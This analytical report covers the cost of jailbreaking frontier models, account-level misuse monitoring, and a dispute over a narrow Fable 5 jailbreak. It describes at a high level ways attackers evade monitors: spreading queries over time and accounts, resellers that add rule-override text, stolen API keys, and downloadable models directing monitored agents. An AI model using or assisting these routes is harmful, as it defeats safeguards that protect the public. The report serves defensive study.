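None of 1,000 random combinations worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that does is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every combination. But UK AISI's specialists found universal jailbreaks that get both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to help with hacking. The test uses only fixed techniques, and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says it is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

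Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and filters separate from the models may be the reason. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini generated anything, and SpaceXAI's blocked over 80% for Grok. Neither company's systems blocked any of the hacking or explosives requests at that stage. Such filters can't fully explain strong results, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks in chemistry with almost no such blocking.

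Grading errors may also have hidden some biology jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 graded answers and found that the automated graders had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of every technique's successes, a technique that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate must have varied, because the graders counted ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the true number is more likely to be above FAR.AI's count than below it.

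### From spending to a price

The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A search that finds no jailbreak can still give a lower bound on the cost of finding one. The calculation for bounties in which nobody found a jailbreak works for dollars as well as hours. At 95% confidence, the average cost of finding a jailbreak is at least a third of what the searcher spent. For example, if a searcher spent $6,000 without success, the lower bound would be $2,000.

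FAR.AI's $14,200 comes from a longer calculation in its technical report. It imagines an attacker who takes combinations in random order and screens each one on eight requests. The attacker drops any combination that succeeds on fewer than four, and gives the others a full test of 103 requests, about the number it takes to tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

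cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N*/*W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one request, *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, and *N* is the number of combinations in the pool. *W* is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker has to work through *N*/*W* combinations to find one that does. *R* raises the price if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker is less likely to come across one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas.

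If no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. FAR.AI then replaces *W* with −ln(0.05), which is about 3, the same factor as in the simple rule. With a pool of 1,000 random combinations, the attacker would have to try about 334. Dividing $14,200 by 334 gives about $43 per combination, or 41 cents per request if every combination gets the full 103 requests.

The $14,200 bound calls for more caution than the ranking of the models. An attacker who screens first would send most combinations only eight requests, and at 41 cents each the bound would be about $1,100. Yet Timm and colleagues give $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens. They also give it for biology on Grok 4.5, although a third of their total spending on the random search against Grok is only about $1,200. They don't explain why such different cases have the same bound, so it looks more like a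 common cap than a separate estimate for each model. The ranking doesn't depend on the bound, and when the team varied its assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

Even a correct bound would apply only to the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $1,420 would still have about a one in ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

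The same formula gives these prices by domain for the two weaker models:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the screen would pay roughly five to eleven times as much in the domains where the search succeeded. The method of calculation also affects which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak by simple averaging, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI broke the model. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 average if it was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology, although the announcement gives the impression that $58 buys harmful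 answers in every domain.

All these prices date from July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

### The Minimal Standard

Along with the prices, FAR.AI published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination in the test, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fell short of the standard.

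The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that some already use in their products. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that read encoded text and consider the earlier conversation, along with monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activity. They also want developers to train models not to let a user's message override the developer's rules, and to test techniques both singly and in combination. A company whose model fails has left a gap that its competitors know how to close. Failure is therefore strong evidence of weak safeguards, even if one doubts the dollar estimates.

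A pass is much weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 withstood all 1,500 combinations, but UK AISI's red team broke it. Developers could also train their models to resist the listed techniques without making them any safer against others. FAR.AI has withheld some of its attacks and plans to revise the standard, which should help with that problem.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. Both uses seem sensible, since the test is cheap and applies the same attacks to every company's model. Treating a pass as proof of safety would go beyond what the standard's designers claim.

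### Other measures of difficulty

Researchers usually report the percentage of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that this can hide large differences in effort. If an attack breaks one model on the first try and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries scores both as complete failures. Counting the tries would separate the two models, but it would ignore that some attacks need far more computing per try than others.

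Their alternative is to count arithmetic operations. They add up the operations performed by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges the answers, then report the total needed for half of the attacks to succeed. The idea comes from conventional security, where engineers rate a system by its "work factor", the computing effort an attacker needs to break it.

How much more computing it takes to break a larger model depends on the attack. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, an attack that searches mathematically for an effective string of text needed 20 times as much computing on the larger one. Simple prompt templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and their success rate within ten tries fell only from 99% to 94%. Attackers can use whichever method is cheapest, so a defence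 that hinders only the expensive attack adds little protection.

The researchers tested only small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so none of these numbers carries over to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Hours of computing can also cost very little. The mathematical search took three to ten hours on a single graphics chip for 200 harmful requests. At an illustrative $1 an hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request.

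The security company Gray Swan uses a simpler measure for current models, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the November 2026 results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons, and 2.9% and 6.2% on biological weapons.

### When a low success rate is still cheap

The earlier formula for the effort per answer also works for money. If an attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *a*/*p* on average. At a success rate of 1.4%, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average, which would cost about $3.60 at an illustrative fee of 5 cents per attempt. At 0.3%, the average cost would still be under $17. A program can make hundreds of attempts automatically, so a developer can't assume that a defense that fails once in a hundred attempts will deter anyone.

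Differences in the price of an attempt can also reverse a ranking of models by safety. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts at 2 cents each, and another on 5% of attempts at 50 cents each. The first gives harmful answers a fifth as often, but each one costs an attacker $2 on average, compared with $10 for the second. Fees for commercial models vary widely.

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but real attempts aren't. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had that chance, someone who sent 100 of them would be 94% likely to get at least one break. Only about a quarter of the participants got any. Many of the others may have sent just a few messages, but skill probably explains some of the gap. If so, an average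 price would understate what a beginner has to spend and overstate what an expert does.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, attacks that continued over a conversation succeeded more often than single-message attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 (11.2% versus 2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (24.7% versus 2.7%), but less often against three Amazon models.

A break in Gray Swan's sense is also much less than a universal jailbreak. A model could give a harmful answer once in every 70 attempts even if no single technique worked on 54 of FAR.AI's 72 requests. The price of a single break is more relevant to an attacker who needs one answer, and FAR.AI's price to one who needs dozens.

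### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit. Some of the toolkit's building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but turning them into software that combines and grades thousands of attacks takes skill. Suppose a competent programmer could build a cruder version in 100 hours, at $50 an hour. The labor would cost $5,000, more than 80 times the $58 in fees. But whoever built the toolkit could share it, and the next attacker would pay little more than the fees.

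The price of a jailbreak also depends on what the developer charges its customers. If SpaceXAI halved its fees, jailbreaking Grok would cost half as much by FAR.AI's measure, even with the same safeguards. A model that refuses in one short sentence also looks weaker than it is, because each failed attempt uses less computing, and so costs the attacker less, than if the model reasoned at length before refusing.

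The prices also don't include lost accounts. Screening 334 combinations on eight requests each means sending about 2,700 harmful requests in one domain, and a developer that monitors its users might close many accounts before the search ended. For a lone attacker with two or three accounts, losing them could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

Labour and lost accounts raise the true cost of an attack. Techniques outside FAR.AI's toolkit may lower it, because an attacker who already knows a better technique doesn't have to search through the toolkit. UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 suggest that such techniques were available for hacking when FAR.AI ran its test. The $14,200 is therefore a bound on the cost of one method of attack, and a specialist could break the same model for less.

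A cheap jailbreak is worth little if its answers are wrong, and FAR.AI's graders didn't check the answers for accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues as a sign that jailbreaks stop making answers worse as models become more capable. This somewhat overstates the research, which found that some elaborate ciphers still reduced strong models' ability by about a third. But Timm and colleagues are probably right that differences in accuracy wouldn't change the ranking, given how many more jailbreaks they found for two of the models.

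### Are AI-run attacks lowering the price?

AI can do some of the labour that these prices leave out. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had an AI model attack three of Anthropic's models, with no human expert involved. The attacker was an open model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, running on local hardware. It worked through 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from hate speech to hacking. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges found the answer harmful.

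Franco ran two kinds of attack in full against all three models, and 2.7% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. Attacks that rewrote the request after a refusal did much better, and usually succeeded within one or two rewrites. This fits with FAR.AI's results, since FAR.AI tried only fixed techniques and found nothing on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

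These successes are single answers, often on subjects much less dangerous than weapons, so they don't show that an AI attacker can find universal jailbreaks cheaply. Franco describes the harmful answers as cheap to obtain, but also abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. An automated attacker also has to work out which of its successes are real. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes reported by the attack's own scoring, so a novice who relied on that score would mostly have collected useless answers.

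It is also hard to tell whether the price is falling. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it, so the target may have been weaker, the attacker stronger, or both. If the attacker made the difference, developers can't just leave good safeguards alone, because the open models that attackers use keep improving.

UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking is still the best evidence that automated methods can produce universal jailbreaks against strong defences. FAR.AI left such methods out because each needs a long search against the live model and costs substantially more than trying a fixed technique. The $14,200 bound therefore doesn't cover the kind of attack most likely to succeed against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

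Developers can automate their searches too, and they can afford to spend far more than most attackers. Timm and colleagues note that a jailbreak that is easy to find by automatic search is also easy to fix, and that their method could produce millions of examples for training safeguards. If processor time cost, say, $1 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200.

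## What can account-level detection catch?

An attacker who can afford FAR.AI's prices may still run out of accounts. Whether closing accounts stops a project depends on how soon the developer notices the pattern in a user's requests and whether the attacker has another account.

### From a flag to a closed account

OpenAI's automated systems scan what users write and how they behave for signs of rule-breaking. When these systems flag an account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study, or conclude that the user broke the rules. For serious violations, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and the user can appeal.

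OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk that someone will harm others. The user doesn't need to have named a target, a method and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Human review matters because most flags have an innocent explanation. After Anthropic found that its contractors had been using models without biology filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the affected period. According to The Next Web, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic could explain 95% of the flags because it knew who its testers were, but it lacks that information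 about the general public.

### Closing an account at the third flag

Suppose a developer closes an account at its third flag, and flags are independent of each other. If a user sends *n* queries and each has a probability *p* of drawing a flag, the expected number of flags is *λ* = *np*. The probability of reaching three is approximately

P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2)

In an illustrative example, the developer catches an attacker whose account reaches three flags. The attacker sends 200 queries, each with a 5% chance of a flag, so the expected number of flags, *λ*, is 10 and the probability of being caught is 99.7%. A harmless user sends 1,000 queries, each with a 0.05% chance of a flag, so *λ* is 0.5 and the probability of reaching three flags is 1.4%.

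That 1.4% risk is small for one user, but a developer with a million such users would see about 14,000 of them reach the threshold. If ten attackers also reached it, the developer would flag roughly one attacker for every 1,400 harmless users, so it couldn't reasonably close accounts without review. Reviewing the accounts at ten minutes each would take about 2,400 hours.

The risk also varies between users. A harmless user who sends only 100 queries has a 0.002% chance of reaching three flags. A virologist whose ordinary questions each have a 0.5% chance of being flagged has an 88% chance of reaching three within 1,000 queries.

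Catching the attacker on one account doesn't necessarily stop the project. The third flag comes after 60 queries on average (3 divided by 0.05), so the attacker can finish all 200 with about four accounts. If the developer could link every new account to the same person, the project would end after about 60 queries. Someone who needed only 50 answers would have a 54% chance of finishing on one account without a third flag.

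Slow review makes this worse. An attacker who sends 20 queries a day could send another 140 during a week's wait for review, and so complete the project on the first account. The developer could suspend accounts at the third flag and review them afterwards, but then thousands of harmless users would lose access while they waited.

### Reading harmless-looking questions together

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (formerly *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, none of which is a question about how to build a bomb.

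Counting flags works poorly against questions like these. If an attacker splits a project into 200 queries that each have a 0.5% chance of being flagged, the account has only an 8% chance of reaching three flags. The developer has to consider the questions together, which requires knowing that they came from the same user. *Magnet* gives evidence for monitoring users rather than single chats. In its tests, models refused less often when the same requests came in separate sessions than in one conversation, although splitting didn't meaningfully help against every model.

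Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a monitor that read each user's most recent prompts. Attackers could defeat it by sending harmless questions until the monitor no longer read the harmful ones. The researchers therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge the user from those. When Llama-3-70B judged prompts one at a time, it had a 71% chance of ranking a random harmful example above a random harmless one. With the stored prompts, the chance rose to 86%.

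An 86% chance is still far too low to justify closing accounts automatically. When the researchers set the monitor to catch 90% of attackers, between 81% and 87% of the users it flagged were harmless. The paper calls this the false positive rate, but the figures are the share of flags that were wrong. When one in 100 of an attacker's prompts was harmful, 98.5% of the flags were wrong if prompts were judged singly, compared with 87% for the monitor with stored prompts.

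The test was unusually hard because even the harmless users asked questions from a test of weapons-related knowledge, and a current model would probably judge better than Llama-3. But no monitor can be judged well by its catch rate alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends measuring the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate, because a company can reasonably stop or escalate only a small share of harmless traffic.

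### Why searching for a jailbreak is easier to see than using one

Someone searching for a jailbreak fails many times before succeeding. Suppose they make one attempt every two minutes for 40 hours, or 1,200 attempts in total. If the classifiers block and flag half of these, the searcher would collect about 600 flags and reach the third after about 12 minutes. Someone who already has a technique that works 95% of the time would draw only about ten flags in 200 queries, as in the example above.

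Failed attempts also tend to resemble each other. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls high similarity among a user's rejected prompts a strong sign that the user is searching for a jailbreak. Honest users also rephrase refused questions, but presumably not hundreds of times.

Switching accounts doesn't fully hide an attacker's search for a jailbreak. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six people attacked a monitor more than 100,000 times over two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The researchers had built the monitor to find hacking projects spread over several accounts, and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. The attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompts after they changed IDs, so the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated.

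Account-level detection can catch automated searches for jailbreaks in the same way. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses whether the system blocked each input to guide its search, so it has to trigger blocks. A developer that suspends accounts after repeated blocks makes such a search slower and more expensive. But an attacker can search from accounts they are willing to lose and keep an unflagged one for the misuse itself, and anyone who copies a published jailbreak skips the search. Detecting searches therefore protects a model mainly before a technique spreads.

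### What developers caught, and how late

OpenAI reported in February 2025 that people had used its models to obtain remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite this as a case where the company had to compare many users' activity to detect the scheme.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers' software divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks, and gave them to Claude Code separately. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from different sessions.

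Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail on what attackers did before the company banned them.

| Operation | Recorded use of Claude | Results by the time of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen API key, among other access | A French retail chain breached with that key; across the group, more than a terabyte taken from one technology provider |
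| French-speaking activist | A month on stolen keys | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, taken from one campaign platform |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | More than a dozen possible new software flaws found in one month | Student data and citizens' records taken |
| Network of fake dating apps | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Thousands of invented people in conversation with users |
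| Copying campaign by Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July | Training data for several Qwen models |

In all five cases, the attackers had achieved a lot before they lost access. Anthropic rarely says what first drew its attention or how many days passed between the first flag and the ban, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

Delays in review matter most in hacking cases. One of the data thieves went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reached the case the next morning would have been too late to protect that victim but could still have protected later ones. An amateur's weapons project takes weeks or months, which gives the developer many more chances to intervene.

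Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss, as the dating apps show. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The fraud was visible only from the accounts, the servers and the companies behind them.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

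The largest known account networks belong to companies that copy models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. They reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

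Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods and coordinated bursts of traffic. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it relied on details attached to the requests, and some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign produced more than 13 million exchanges in total.

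A weapons project would leave much weaker traces than copying does. Anthropic noticed variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The attacker in the example sends 200 different questions from four accounts, so Anthropic's success against copying is poor evidence that it would link those accounts.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that in some cases no monitor can detect an attack split across accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless part of a harmful program. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three unrelated people. The developer's records are identical either way, so no analysis of them can show which is true.

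If honest users mostly return to established accounts and attackers use new ones, a developer can still treat requests from new accounts more strictly. The paper proves that this can work against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. If the attacker can retry and learn from each block, the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

The researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. No policy stopped the attacks while keeping wrongful blocks to at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. An attacker who learned from being blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. The researchers conclude that better analysis of requests is not enough, and that developers also need measures such as reliable links between identities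 or a cost for creating new ones.

Real attackers may be less careful than the attackers in the proof. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests with similar meanings across accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together. This can work because the pieces of an attack often keep traces of their common purpose.

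With 100 harmless conversations for every attacking one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 55% at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The improvement is useful, but few companies would accept wrongly refusing something in one of every 68 harmless conversations. Real services also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The people attacking it found that renaming files could scatter an attack among several groups, so the researchers compared each request with a set of related groups instead of one.

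### Resold and stolen access

Some attackers never open an account with the developer. Kriminal, a chatbot advertised to criminals, claims to have its own unrestricted AI, but the security company ThreatDown found no such model when it examined the code of Kriminal's website in August 2026. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the service passes customers' messages mainly to SpaceXAI's Grok, along with text meant to override the model's rules, and sells the answers. Kriminal also offers Claude, though the code doesn't show how it gets access.

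The cheapest paid plan costs $12.99 a month for about 200 messages, enough for the whole project in the example. Customers pay in cryptocurrency without an identity check and don't have to know anything about jailbreaking. SpaceXAI sees only the reseller's account, which mixes many people's requests. The other suppliers see even less, since a payment processor, for instance, can see that someone paid but not what for.

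In principle, a reseller should be easier to catch than any one of its customers. Kriminal claims to have handled more than 18,400 messages. If one in 20 were flagged, there would be 920 flags. Kriminal also adds the same block of text to every request, and a developer could search for that text. Its continued operation suggests that either SpaceXAI wasn't monitoring closely or Kriminal replaced accounts as it lost them, but ThreatDown's findings don't show which.

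The cost of new identities can't deter attackers if another company's promotion more than covers it. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a reseller that claims to exploit free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new accounts. Customers of such a service also take a risk, because the operator can read everything they send.

Stolen accounts are harder to recognise because they have a genuine owner and a normal history. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data that criminals stole from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of login tokens that still worked for technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys. The French-speaking activist rotated among stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. If the developer closes such an account,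 an innocent customer loses access and the attacker switches to another key.

### Identity checks and vetted users

Identity checks make it harder to replace a closed account. In the example, an attacker with only one usable identity would get about 60 answers instead of 200. Checks also give the police a name, which may frighten a lone attacker more than a ban would. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that AI companies could follow the example of banks, which must verify their customers' identities. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most.

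Criminals have already gotten around such checks elsewhere. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's September report used software to complete identity verification on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and stored the approved accounts for later. It also sent people to imitation websites that passed them through to the real check, then took over their sessions once they had proved their identity. At an illustrative price of $50 per verified account, the four accounts in the example would cost $200.

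Trusted-access programmes, such as those for Anthropic's Mythos models, require more. Developers can generally learn more about an organisation and its work than about someone who has uploaded a passport photo. But vetted access is more valuable to steal, and Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. That is encouraging, but one case is weak evidence of how a state would fare.

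### Keeping the records

Account-level detection works only if the developer keeps some record of earlier requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* defends Fable 5's 30-day retention rule, which Anthropic later dropped. It says the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but helps in studying and countering jailbreaks.

Keeping transcripts for only 30 days also limits what reviewers can see. By the end of a six-week project, the transcripts from the first 12 days would be gone. If flags expired along with the transcripts, an attacker could keep the number of active flags low by spreading the work out. Two hundred queries over a year would draw ten flags, but fewer than one on average in any 30-day period. Three flags might still fall close together at some point, and few attackers would want to wait a year.

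When a customer allows no data retention, classifiers can still block requests as they arrive. A developer could also count the blocks without storing any text, which would be enough to apply the three-flag rule. But a reviewer who saw only the count couldn't tell a virologist from an attacker. OpenAI's proposed system for detecting misuse across conversations without keeping the data would have to solve that problem or leave more decisions to software.

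Keeping records reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's past conversations for questions that serve the same hidden goal. It acknowledges that companies would have to store and search sensitive histories, which creates problems of consent and access. Its limitations section describes the method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defence. Monitoring across accounts intrudes further on privacy because it compares strangers' conversations with each other.

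Investigations can also expose the private data of people who never chose to use the service. In ten days, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic found internal code and live passwords from several Chinese companies in the same request records that revealed the fraud.

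### Models that no developer can monitor

Account-level detection can't catch people who run a downloaded model on their own computer, because they need no account and the developer never sees their requests. Rapid7, a security company, finds that most criminal AI services wrap commercial services, use jailbreaks, or adapt downloadable models instead of building their own. Closing accounts can disrupt a service that depends on a commercial model, but not one that runs entirely on downloaded software.

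Attackers can also combine a downloadable model with a monitored one, keeping the openly harmful part of the work away from the monitor. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gave hard hacking exercises to gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, and it solved none of them alone. When it directed several GPT-5.2 agents, each given only a narrow task described as ordinary engineering, it solved between 37% and 40%. A standard monitor with a modest false positive rate caught only about a fifth of these attacks, but it caught nearly all attacks that kept the split-up work in a single conversation.

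As downloadable models improve, attackers need less help from models whose use developers can monitor. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured this with harmful biology questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, did no better than chance on its own but answered 51% correctly with help from GPT-5. The much larger Qwen3-235B answered 73% correctly on its own, and GPT-5's help added nothing, so closing that attacker's GPT-5 account would not have changed the score.

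## How serious is a narrow jailbreak?

Even a well-defended model has some jailbreaks, so its developer, and sometimes a government, must decide how much each one matters. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a technique that had led Claude Fable 5 to point out a few software flaws. Anthropic considered the technique minor, but the government responded by restricting the model worldwide, and it was unavailable for almost three weeks.

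### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anyone who got past all of Fable's cyber safeguards would therefore have roughly what Mythos users have. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined.

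Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying vulnerabilities. Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. If that date is right, officials had less than a day to check the finding before they acted.

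The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

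On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that may still get through lack the detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and a variation on it might succeed more often.

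Anthropic also accepted closer supervision. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

### The government's grounds

The government's formal reasons concerned foreign militaries. HEAL Security reports that Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service will use a product.

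Neither ground depends on whether a jailbreak is narrow, and Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the concern. The connection to a jailbreak comes from the official who told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. Amazon's report, however, was about Fable 5. The official may have been imprecise, but a technique that turned Fable into Mythos would be a universal jailbreak, and by Anthropic's account Amazon had found nothing that broad.

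The order also covered Mythos 5, whose few users already had looser safeguards and so had less need for a jailbreak. Officials were probably worried about the model's abilities themselves, and Amazon's report gave them a reason to act immediately.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) finds a factual basis for the department's judgement about foreign military-intelligence services, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But the rules the department used are tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, and the firm calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review also questions the order's legal basis, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than any particular output. The worry behind the order could be justified even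 if the order was unlawful.

The best argument for taking a narrow jailbreak seriously is that this model was unusually capable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Unlocking one behaviour of a weak model gives an attacker very little, but with a model this strong it might be enough, because a single unknown flaw in software that thousands of companies run could let an attacker into all of them. Mayer Brown's point about the models' abilities fits this argument, but it doesn't establish whether Amazon's technique could unlock those abilities.

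### What the tests established

Anthropic's defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. On the day of the order, it described the method as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, minor and already known. It later found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

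These comparisons are good evidence about the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A technique that finds easy flaws in one codebase might find harder ones in another. To find out, someone would have to try it on software with flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the only comparisons it gives are for the flaws Amazon found.

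The exploit code also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. The company classes writing exploits as a high-risk use that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Amazon's technique therefore arguably got past the safety margin at least once, even if the result was useless to an attacker.

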